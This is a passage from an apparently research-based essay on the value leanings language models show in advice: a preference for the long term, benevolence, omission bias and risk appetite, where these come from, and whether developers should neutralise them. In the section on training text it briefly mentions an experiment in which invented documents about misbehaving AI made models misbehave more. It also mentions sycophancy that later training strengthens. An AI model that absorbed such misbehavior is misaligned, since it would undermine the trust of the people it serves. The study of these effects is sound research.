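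That can't be the full explanation, because achievement also had a higher overall winning rate than connection on Reddit. The stakes probably account for much of the rest. An achievement option on Reddit might be a promotion that leaves less time for friends, with nobody in danger. The categories also differ. Schwartz's benevolence means protecting the welfare of people close to you, while Chen and colleagues' category also covers loyalty and commitment, including a value called "perseverance in love", which could mean staying with a partner you should leave.

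The tests also differ in answer format, since the Reddit test forced a choice and CFProbe's ordinary questions allowed free answers. In a free answer, a model could tell someone to take the distant job and visit home every month, and a judge could score that highly on both values. Giving the same models both sets of dilemmas in both formats would show how much the dilemmas and the format each affect the results.

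### Patience and appetite for risk

Financial advice offers a way to put a number on a leaning toward the future. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these prompts to GPT-5.2 and simulated people who followed its advice every year of their lives. They then worked out what preferences would lead an ideal planner to similar savings and investments. The planner maximizes the expected value of this sum over all years t:

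Σ β^t × c_t^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c_t is spending in year t and β is the weight of each year relative to the one before. Economists normally expect β to be a little below 1, because people prefer to enjoy things sooner. The other parameter, γ, measures aversion to risk.

| Prompt | Model | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by survey respondents | GPT-5.2 | 1.034 | 5.3 |
| Written by survey respondents | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.054 | 5.1 |
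| Written by survey respondents | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.032 | 5.3 |
| Structured, written by researchers | GPT-5.2 | 0.990 | 4.7 |

A planner with a β of 1.034 gives the benefit of spending money 30 years from now 2.7 times the weight of the same benefit today. With a β of 0.990, the future benefit gets about three quarters of the weight of today's. The structured prompt supplied full financial details and mentioned planning over a lifetime, which means that much of the unusual patience depends on how people ask.

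The lean toward saving may also reflect habit more than a considered priority. Nearly a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and over 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of assets, a popular rule of thumb. After a job loss, recommended spending fell by about half, in line with income, even when people had savings to draw on. An ideal planner would use those savings and barely cut back. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may be deliberately demanding, because people tend to save less than they are told to.

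Models look patient on questionnaires too. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard set of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. The answers give a discount rate k, where a sum A after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. Claude and Gemini models both had a k of 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for people without an addiction in an earlier study. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $86 now to the models and $43 to the people. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0041 when it answered as a heroin user, still only about a third of the human rate. The questionnaire is well known, so the models may have recognized it, and choosing for oneself differs from advising someone else.

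GPT-5.2 recommended taking more investment risk than the survey respondents did. On average, it suggested putting around 65% of financial wealth in shares, while they held about 30%. For people between 25 and 45, however, its advice was more cautious than that of the economic model, which favors a high proportion of shares early in life. GPT-5.2 also recommended a higher proportion of shares when otherwise identical prompts labeled the user a man rather than a woman.

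Other research finds no common default. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) describes Gemini as moderately willing to take risks and very consistent, Llama as more cautious, and GPT as moderately aggressive and the most variable. All three adjusted to different degrees when given a different investor's profile.

Models may also tailor their advice to the wrong facts about a person. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that investment advice followed the client's stated tolerance for risk and largely ignored age, income, time horizon and the need for ready cash. A self-described risk-taker who needs the money next year could get an unsuitable portfolio. Results were more favorable in the life-cycle simulation, where GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares as people aged beyond 45 and lowered its saving rate by about 10 percentage points when a prompt mentioned financial hardship.

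### Leaning toward inaction

In moral dilemmas, some models have favored doing nothing. People often judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm caused by failing to act, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found a stronger form of this bias in models. Its first study compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with people on 22 realistic dilemmas, and the models usually endorsed inaction.

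The models' omission bias, a tendency to favor inaction, is easy to confuse with their habit of answering "no", because a "no" to a question like "Should I report my colleague?" also recommends inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found the omission bias again in a second study with 490 people. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still showed both tendencies in more natural dilemmas, where people showed neither.

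The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current advisors. It also doesn't show that models generally prefer leaving things alone. In the Reddit dilemmas, the growth option often means changing something, such as moving to a city, and models tended to favor it. A model could discourage people from breaking a promise, even to prevent harm, and still encourage them to leave their jobs.

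### Which leanings recur

The leaning toward the future has the broadest support. It appears in forced choices between business strategies, in savings advice based on ordinary people's prompts, and in choices between money now and money later. Because these tests have little in common, one badly worded question is unlikely to have produced the pattern. The exception is the business simulation, where GPT-5 neglected the new battery.

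Models also repeatedly put other people ahead of status and personal gain. All ten models in CFProbe scored benevolence far above power and achievement, and the older models that Cheung and colleagues tested were more altruistic than people. The popularity of consensus in CCD-Bench fits this pattern. But the Reddit evidence suggests that models don't favor preserving a relationship at the expense of someone's own development.

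Whether models favor growth or security depends on the test. They favored growth on career questions, but security scored above self-direction in nine of the ten models CFProbe tested and above stimulation in all ten. "Security" can mean a steady job in one dilemma and government surveillance in another, so models may have no single leaning toward or against it. Appetite for risk varies with the model and the baseline, and the contrasts between developers come from scenarios selected because models disagreed. The omission bias held up across two studies by the same team, but it is worth retesting on newer models because Oh and Demberg found that option labels can change moral judgments.

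A recurring leaning can still be good advice for the people in the sample. More than a fifth of every age group that Choukhmane and colleagues surveyed had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. Many of these people would benefit from saving more, even if a β above 1 is too high for a lifetime plan.

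## Why models lean, and what a leaning means

When models from competing developers nearly all recommend the long term, as Romasanta and colleagues found, the cause could be the text they learned from, the training that came afterward, the developers' specifications or the test itself. The long term may also just be good advice for most people who ask. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different experimental results:

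| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| The training text praises one pole | A base model, which has only learned to predict text, already leans that way, and the leaning varies with the language of the question |
| Later training adds the leaning | The base model leans little or not at all, and the finished model leans strongly |
| The developer's specification asks for it | Copies of one model trained on different specifications lean differently |
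| The test produces it | Neutral names for the poles weaken the leaning |
| It is a defensible default | The leaning weakens or reverses for people it would harm |

### The averaging argument

Romasanta and colleagues blame the training text. According to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*, they think models pick up ideas that blogs, talks and corporate documents keep repeating. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a paper on language models in business strategy, has a fuller version of the argument:

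1. A model learns frequent patterns in text faster and more firmly than rare ones.
2. When it answers, a few common continuations therefore get most of the probability.
3. The usual methods of choosing the next token rarely pick an unlikely one.
4. The answer thus tends to express what people have most often written about the subject.

The paper acknowledges that "mean" is a loose word for this. In its example, if 90% of texts attribute *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10% to Marlowe, a model will almost always answer Shakespeare, which is the most common answer, not an average. In value tradeoffs, a modest majority in the text can therefore produce a nearly unanimous leaning. If 60% of management writing favors local freedom, a model that made recommendations in proportion would choose freedom 60% of the time, but one that always gave the most likely answer would choose it every time.

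The argument explains less well why a model would give advice that ignores the situation. The most common answer depends on the prompt, as the paper says, and people who write about firms three weeks from insolvency don't usually recommend ten-year investments. A model that repeated what people write would therefore change its advice to fit the firm's situation.

The average text also differs from the average opinion. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of people. The models relied on different moral principles from the people and from one another, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. If models only averaged much the same text, the more capable ones should be more alike.

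### What base models already contain

Reward models score answers during later training so that the main model can learn to give high-scoring ones. Developers usually build them from existing language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looks for values in ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma, using 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The base versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way.

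The researchers then trained new reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed as the number of preference comparisons grew, and most of it was gone after roughly 100,000. With a third base model, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000. Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained by a different method still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons.

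These two sets of words resemble growth and connection in the Reddit dilemmas, but the study doesn't explain why models favored growth there. Even the Llama-based reward models had more relationship words (3.7 on average) than achievement words (2.3) among their ten highest-scoring answers, and a model that rates love as the greatest thing ever can still advise someone to drop a friend.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pretrained base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each on its own set of instructions and answers and on the other's, using three random seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently depending on whether the prompt gives its survival rate or its death rate. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. This is good evidence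 that the base matters, but the models are small and old, and errors of reasoning may not develop in the same way as leanings between two good things.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all seven base models it examined already distinguished moral language from ordinary social norms internally. Later training rearranged these distinctions. But a model can recognize both loyalty and fairness without preferring one to the other.

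The best test of the training-text explanation would change only the training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes such an experiment, in which Tice and colleagues trained models on invented documents about misbehaving AI systems and the models then misbehaved more. A researcher could instead train models on invented documents that praise central control, then ask those models the manager's question.

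### What later training adds

Christian and colleagues use a standard formula for training with a reward model. In its ideal form, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x becomes

P_final(y | x) = P_base(y | x) × exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z

where r is the reward, β is how strongly the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose all long-term answers earn one reward and all short-term answers another. The formula then simplifies to

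logit P_final(long) = logit P_base(long) + β·(r_long − r_short)

In log-odds, a finished model's leaning is the leaning it inherited from the base model plus whatever the reward adds. If the base model recommends the long term 55% of the time and the reward adds 1.4, the finished model recommends it 83% of the time. A base model that started at 83%, with no difference in reward, would also finish at 83%. Tests of the finished model alone can't distinguish these two cases, so researchers need to test the base model too.

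The formula also shows when the averaging argument stops applying. Suppose only 5% of a base model's answers to the manager ask a follow-up question, but raters like these answers so much that the reward multiplies their odds by 100. The finished model then asks a question 84% of the time, even if people rarely write that way. *Mean Articulation Machines* discusses human feedback mainly as a way to make answers more natural and less often false. It also says that scientific breakthroughs are out of reach for language models, a claim that AI results in mathematics made outdated in 2026. Reinforcement still doesn't entirely remove the influence of the training text, because the reward model inherits values from that text too.

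*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama and Qwen base models through later training, using 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration. The models' positions changed quickly during the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. When a small Llama model learned from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 points and nearly peaked within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the share of neutral answers barely changed and the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat encouraged neutrality because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral replies.

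The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it seldom changes the values set by the first stage, because the two answers in a standard pair usually express similar values. "Seldom" is a little strong, since one method, SimPO, raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs whose answers expressed contrasting values, preference optimization changed the models' positions, and the changes varied by method.

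A small majority in the training answers can become a larger one in the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They trained three base models on mixtures in which the first group supplied a share p of the answers, from 0% to 100%, and defined amplification for p above one half as

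Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p

Agr(p) is the share of the model's matching answers that side with the first group. If 70% of the training answers come from that group and the model sides with it 85% of the time, amplification is 15 points. All five training sequences amplified the majority on questions covered in training. Sequences ending in GRPO, a reinforcement method that compares several of the model's own answers, amplified it least. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the original mixture, so results from models that answer with a single letter may exaggerate how much a reasoning model leans.

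Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the output of models with these preferences. The smaller models acquired the preferences even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Another possible reason rival developers' models agree, then, is that some learned from the same model's answers.

Some tendencies come almost entirely from later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models, except for one Qwen model, almost never changed an answer to follow a misleading cue such as a suggested answer. Later training made the internal signal behind this behavior three to five times as strong. An equivalent comparison for leanings in business advice would present the seven strategy tensions to base and finished versions of the same models.

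### Specifications and languages

A specification can give a model a general preference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama base model, each on documents about a different specification. One specification attributed a set of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other attributed them to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then learned from the same conversations about cheese. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

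Specifications can also make different models more alike. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 11 short constitutions for characters such as "sarcastic" and "loving". Each model then chose which of two traits to adopt in a conversation, from a set of about 150. The average correlation between the models' trait rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after. All three learned from example answers by the same teacher model, which probably contributed. The training also changed how the models answered more than what they said, so a shared constitution might give two models the same tone without making them agree on central control.

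These experiments show that a specification could cause a leaning. But specifications could explain a leaning that competing models share only if several developers asked for much the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found that models from different developers often had different priorities even when their training had similar aims.

Asking the same question in several languages could help show whether a leaning comes from training text or from the specification. If management writing is more favorable to central control in Japanese than in English, a leaning against central control should weaken more in Japanese if it was learned from text than if it comes from the specification. There is little evidence on this. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, ran more than 600 simulations in Japanese and English, in which ten copies of a model talked under growing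 social pressure. In Japanese, ethical instructions widened the gap between what Llama's copies wrote privately and how they behaved in public. None of the other three models reproduced the full pattern. Language effects may therefore differ between models, but the study relied on keyword counts and did not test advice.

### How much the labels matter

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) tested how flattering names affect judgments of cybersecurity strategies. When the researchers renamed a poor strategy "optimal defender" without changing the strategy itself, the average score from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok rose from 1.76, between "very bad" and "bad", to 3.44, between "average" and "good".

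Some specialized models choose from a list of options, each with a name and a definition. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) kept the definitions and replaced the names with neutral letters, which changed 52.4% of one model's decisions on questions with three to sixteen options. Accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%, so the model had been relying on the names.

Names can also carry useful information. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that removing uninformative names raised accuracy on policy questions from 74% to 89%, while removing informative names from a classification task lowered it from 85% to 81%. The strategy study still needs a version with plain labels. But labels can't explain every leaning, because people who asked for savings advice in their own words also got answers that favored the future.

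### Does the model value what it recommends?

A leaning could survive all these checks and still be only a habit of giving certain answers. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Center for AI Safety argue that larger models have something more, a system of values. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed each pair in both orders. They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model prefers an outcome, treating it as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

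P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x has a mean utility of 1, the other option has a mean of 0, and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should choose x 92% of the time. When these utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the preferences fit a single ordering.

Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fitted larger models' preferences better. The largest models had cyclic preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the utilities describe more than how models choose between "A" and "B".

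Larger models also had more similar utilities, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because their training text overlaps. Christian and colleagues found that the gap between Llama and Gemma over "freedom" and "love" mostly grew with model size. Both findings can be true, since models can agree more across 500 outcomes while diverging on one pair of values.

Critics object that a good fit doesn't show that a model has values. Khan and colleagues had already shown that GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country disappeared when the model could choose a neutral option. In 2026, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar's *Incoherent Values?* tested whether preferences carry over to slightly different outcomes. The researchers wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 outcomes and compared all seven with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative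 should still prefer it when the outcome is improved.

GPT-5.4 kept the right order across all seven versions in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 76% and 80%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4 in both settings, so coherence did not consistently increase with model size. The models almost always picked the stronger version when they compared two versions directly, which means they could identify the order but failed to apply it. Failures were most common on religion and personal freedom, topics on which people also disagree.

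Ajayi and colleagues' main score is harsh because it counts a single small dip among seven results as a failure, even though 77% of the series showed a significant overall trend. It is also lenient, because a model that ignored the improvements completely would produce a flat line and pass. Opus 4.6's lines were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect a lack of response to the facts. The base version of GLM-4.5 kept the order in only 10% of cases, against 80% for the finished version without reasoning. This gap doesn't prove that later training creates coherent values, because the researchers scored the base model by its token probabilities and the finished one by its answers, and both followed a rising or falling line about equally well.

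For a leaning to count as a value, it should meet at least three conditions:

- **Stability:** it survives changes of wording and setting. This isn't enough alone, since Fukui found that Llama's consistency came largely from formulaic repetition.
- **Generality:** it appears in situations unlike those in training. The affordability preference that spread from cheese to transport meets this condition. By contrast, when Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to one of its tests, misbehavior fell on that test but not in separate audits.
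- **Influence on action:** it affects what the model does as well as what it advises. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 16 values when asked with the ranking implied by their choices of action. The correlations were −0.12 and −0.32, so the stated rankings were no use for predicting the choices.

The leaning toward the long term appears in both strategy and savings advice, which suggests that it is fairly general. There is also some evidence that it has an internal cause. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports that adding a signal to the activations of a small Qwen model more than tripled the relative odds of long-term answers and shifted the model's free writing from urgent problems toward strategy. The leaning is less evident in models' actions, since GPT-5 severely underfunded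 research on the new battery in the business simulation. It is therefore safer to treat the leaning as a tendency in advice than as a goal that a model would pursue with its own budget.

### Can a leaning correct human impatience?

A leaning can be useful whether or not it is a value. The leaning toward the long term is the easiest to defend as a default because people often give too much weight to the near future, as *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes. The leaning toward differentiation is harder to defend. The same argument would need evidence that managers are too quick to compete on price.

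A correction also has to be about the right size, and the evidence on size is mixed. On the money questionnaire, Claude and Gemini models were far more patient than people, but the models' discount rate still made $100 in a year worth only $63 now, so they would turn down a 50% annual return. The savings advice, with its β above 1, erred in the other direction. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose for a user between $100 now and another sum later, then calculates the annual interest rate that the choices imply. This measure is easier to judge because users can compare that rate with the rate on their own savings or debts.

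Suppose two people ask whether to put a $5,000 bonus into a retirement account they can't touch for 30 years. Ana has a steady job and six months of savings, and usually spends her bonuses on things she regrets. At 6% a year, her $5,000 would grow to about $28,700. Ben has no savings, and his contract ends in two months. If he puts his bonus in the account and then has to borrow $5,000 at 24%, he will pay about $1,200 in interest over a year while the account earns him $300. Recommending the account to both would correct Ana's impatience, but Ben wants to keep the cash because he may soon need it, not because he is impatient.

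A researcher could test the corrective reading by asking the question with Ana's facts, with Ben's, and with neither. A model with a defensible default would recommend the account to Ana, advise Ben against it, and lean toward it when given no facts about the person. If the answer is the same all three times, the model isn't adjusting to the person's facts, and its answer only happens to suit Ana.

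The Qwen study included a simpler test of this kind, with 30 models and 960 investment prompts. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the user needed the money within one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 chose the smaller sum 95% to 100% of the time, although the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. The small Qwen model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options.

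Leading models can therefore set the leaning aside when a prompt gives a clear deadline. Ben's case is harder because he may not think to mention his contract, and even if he does, a model may ignore it. The study of investment advice found that models largely ignored a client's need for ready cash.

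## The case for removing the leaning

A leaning that suits people like Ana also reaches people like Ben, because the same model advises both. Someone who wants developers to remove leanings altogether could argue:

1. The question has no right answer, so an advisor has no ground for favoring a side.
2. An advisor that favors the same side with very many users changes what a society chooses.
3. Nobody agreed to that change.
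4. Developers should therefore remove the leaning.

The conclusion also needs an unstated premise, that developers have something better to put in the leaning's place.

### Defaults without a right answer

Contrary to the first premise, there can be a reason to suggest one option first even when neither is better. Suppose the manager could reverse a tightening of control with one email, whereas taking powers back from a dozen team leaders would mean a year of quarrels. That is a reason to try tightening first, though it doesn't show that control matters more than flexibility. A manager who prefers freedom might accept it because the trial would be easy to reverse. A critic can reply that caution is another value whose weight nobody supplied. That is fair, so someone has to defend each default separately.

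Human advisors have leanings too. A consultant who has spent twenty years decentralizing banks will probably recommend decentralization, and few people think she should toss a coin instead. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) states that any reply to a question with "no universal right answer", such as whether to take a new job, inevitably reflects certain values. If the lack of a right answer were enough to make a leaning objectionable, nearly all advice on such questions would be objectionable. The difference between the consultant and the model must therefore lie in the second premise.

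### A small tilt and a million people

Suppose a million managers ask the question and would split evenly without advice. If the advisor's leaning moves 5% of the million from freedom to control, 550,000 choose control and 450,000 choose freedom, a gap of 100,000. If it instead moves 5% of those who would have chosen freedom, the gap is 50,000.

The size of the shift depends on how often people follow the advice:

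change in the share choosing control = f × (q − p)

Here p is the share who would choose control without advice, q is the share of answers that recommend it, and f is the share of people who do whatever the advisor recommends. A model that recommends control 75% of the time moves 5% of the million managers if one in five follows it.

Suppose 1,000 consultants replaced the model, each advising 1,000 managers. Each consultant leans as strongly as the model and moves 50 clients, but is equally likely to lean toward control or freedom. Their leanings would mostly cancel, and the typical net movement would be about 1,600 people (50 × √1,000) instead of 50,000. But real consultants went to similar business schools and read the same books, and a correlation of just 0.1 between their leanings would raise the typical figure to about 16,000. The model's effect is still larger, but the fair comparison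 is with human advice that already moves people in the same direction.

A 5% tilt also does little to make companies alike. The chance that two randomly chosen managers made different choices falls from 50% to 49.5%. It would fall to 18% if everyone followed a model that recommended control nine times in ten. The worry about a uniform society therefore depends on heavy reliance on AI advice. In a vote, a 5% tilt would reverse any result that freedom would have won by less than ten points. But managers decide separately, so nothing comparable happens when the share choosing control passes 50%.

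The evidence that advice is becoming uniform comes mostly from tests of models. The strategy study and Collier's experiment both found that competing models give much the same advice, but neither tracked what people did with it. That advice could reach many people, since Anthropic refers to millions of conversations a day on Claude.ai alone, although only some involve value tradeoffs. The same research analyzed 300,000 conversations and found that the values Claude expresses, such as emotional warmth or rigor, vary by model and language, which is a reason to expect some variety.

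The third premise holds for most leanings because users seldom know about them. But users didn't agree to receive coin tosses or refusals either, so a developer that replaced the leaning with one of these would also influence a million people without asking. The fact that users haven't agreed to a leaning is at least as good a reason to tell them about it as to remove it.

### Four meanings of neutral

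Whether removing the leaning is an improvement depends on what the manager gets instead. Suppose 70% of managers would choose freedom if they got no advice, and a fifth of managers follow any recommendation they receive.

| Meaning of neutral | Reply to the manager | Share choosing freedom afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Even random split | "Tighten" or "free the teams", with equal probability | 66% |
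| Refusal | No recommendation or discussion | 70% |
| Equal presentation | The case for each side | 70%, if the arguments move equal numbers each way |
| Matching human views | "Free the teams" in 70% of conversations and "tighten" in 30% | 70% |

The even split moves 40,000 of a million managers toward control. It leaves the total unchanged only when people would have split evenly anyway. It is also strange for the individual manager, who may get opposite advice on Monday and Tuesday. Any persuasive reasons the model adds would have played no part in the choice. Honest advice would have to disclose that the side was picked at random, which the manager could have done without a model.

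Matching the spread of human views preserves the overall split among managers, but the advice each manager gets is just as arbitrary. Developers would also have to decide whose views to match, and a model that kept reproducing this year's split would slow any change in those views. If managers are too quick to chase quarterly earnings, the advisor would keep encouraging the same proportion of them to do so.

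*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) compares eight approximations of neutrality, including refusal and equal presentation. It credits refusal with fairness, safety and clarity, but not with usefulness or user control. If the AI refuses to advise the manager, the company keeps its existing arrangement or the most insistent director wins. A model can also refuse unevenly, declining to argue for control but arguing for freedom. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's earlier objection to neutrality by refusal: "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

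Fisher and colleagues use the term avoidance for a softer version of refusal, in which a model says something related without answering. Their example is a question about how much of a budget should go to schools. A model that replies with the current percentage states a fact, but a reader may take it as an endorsement. Telling the manager that head office currently approves refunds above $50 would have the same problem.

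Equal presentation is the most useful of the four for a manager who wants to think the decision through. Fisher and colleagues call it reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea that reasonable people hold conflicting views. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answers can become long. Equal space can also make a weak argument look as strong as a good one. If two local teams have concealed losses, giving each side a paragraph misleads the manager about how well the facts support each one. Presenting only two sides also leaves out mixed arrangements, such as a central spending limit. The model's leaning can therefore still affect the answer, because the model has to judge when the facts favor one side and which options to include.

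None of the eight approximations satisfies all five of Fisher and colleagues' criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. Uniform neutrality, which means treating every user alike, comes closest. But a model that told every manager to tighten control would count as uniformly neutral.

Another of their proposals, "neutrality through diversity", is relevant to the argument about scale. It allows individual systems to lean as long as they lean in different directions, as newspapers do. If half of the managers used an advisor that favored control and half used one that favored freedom, the leanings would cancel out overall, even though neither advisor was neutral. At present, managers can't get this variety on most strategy questions by switching between the leading models.

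### The trilemma of correctness, non-bias and usefulness

Venugopal models the conflict between correctness, freedom from bias and usefulness on the CAP theorem in computer science, which concerns data stored on several connected machines. When the connection between them fails, the system has to refuse some requests or risk returning outdated data. Venugopal's counterpart to the failed connection is an underdetermined question like the manager's. Three requirements then apply:

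- Strong correctness: the facts in the prompt entail the answer.
- Strict non-bias: the model doesn't favor an answer unless the facts justify doing so.
- Decisive usefulness: the model gives a concrete answer.

With two possible answers and no facts that rank them, the argument has four steps:

1. A decisive model picks one of the two answers.
2. Strict non-bias forbids picking either.
3. The facts entail neither answer, so neither is strongly correct.
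4. No reply can meet all three requirements.

The conclusion follows, but mostly from the definitions. Steps 1 and 2 contradict each other even without the correctness requirement, and steps 1 and 3 rule out a correct decisive answer even without the non-bias requirement. Correctness and non-bias never conflict, since a refusal satisfies both. In an ordinary trilemma, you can keep any two of the three properties, but here the only choice is between being decisive and being both correct and unbiased.

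Step 2 is also stricter than Venugopal's definition, which only rules out presenting one answer as uniquely preferable without stating an assumption. A response could state that nothing in the question favors either side and that the model picked control at random. That response is decisive and presents neither option as better, so it meets the definition but violates step 2.

Strong correctness is also too strict a standard, because facts rarely entail practical advice. Even for a firm three weeks from insolvency, the facts don't entail "keep the cash", since an unexpected investor might call tomorrow. By this standard, almost every request for advice is a hard case, and the trilemma no longer distinguishes questions with no right answer from questions whose right answer is uncertain.

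The practical part of the paper is better. In one example, student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while student B has 8.7 and severe need. A model can answer that A should get the scholarship if the award is based on merit, and B if it is based on need. Each half is correct given its condition, and the model hasn't hidden a preference. With the scores from the manager's original weighted sum, the equivalent reply is that the manager should tighten control if it deserves more than 60% of the weight, and give the teams more freedom if it deserves less.

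For a manager who can say roughly how much control matters, that reply is better than all four kinds of neutrality. The leaning can remain, though, if the model produced the scores. If the model rates the flexibility of freed teams at 10 instead of 9, the threshold rises from 60% to about 64%, and some managers who would have tightened control will free their teams instead.

### The political precedent

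Developers have worked harder to reduce political leanings than leanings in business or personal advice, partly because of political pressure. Fortune (2025) describes the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal of treating opposing viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", which is a form of equal presentation. Anthropic tested six models, and the even-handedness scores reported in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) included 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. All of these models are now about a year old or older. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) restated the goal as "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced" responses.

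The scores depend partly on which model grades the responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader on 250 prompts. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed although one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Small score differences between the top models therefore mean little.

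Fisher and colleagues argue that these efforts can never fully succeed. A moderate position is still a position, and doing nothing favors whoever is already stronger. Even the reasons for being neutral, such as tolerance, are values that some people reject. It is also hard to predict whether effects will be neutral or verify that intentions are. These points count against perfect neutrality, but they don't make every model equally biased. Fisher and colleagues accept this, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. For the manager, a reply that fairly describes both arrangements is closer to neutral than "tighten control".

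Their own tests show how well models avoided taking sides by early 2025. They asked models 150 political questions, each in 20 formats. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without flagging it in about 21%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human checkers agreed with its classifications for 75% of a small sample.

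But even-handedness about politics may not extend to strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored high on the political test, but in the small strategy pilot it usually failed to argue for the option it disfavored, such as aggressive competition. The tests differ in design, so this comparison is tentative.

The reasons for neutrality are also weaker in business than in politics. Citizens have to live under the winner of an election whether or not they took a model's advice, and a company that influences millions of votes has power that nobody gave it. If a thousand firms tighten control because of a model's advice, the consequences fall mainly on those firms and their employees, and many can reverse the decision. A manager has also usually asked for a recommendation, whereas someone who asks for help understanding a ballot measure may not want one.

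### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organizes the company's rules around five values, two of which conflict on the manager's question. Human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves" in the wording of Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), favors setting out both sides. Faithfulness to human intent means helping people pursue what matters to them, and a manager who writes "just tell me which" wants a recommendation. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it asked models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". An unintended leaning can steer users just as effectively, though it isn't quite an agenda.

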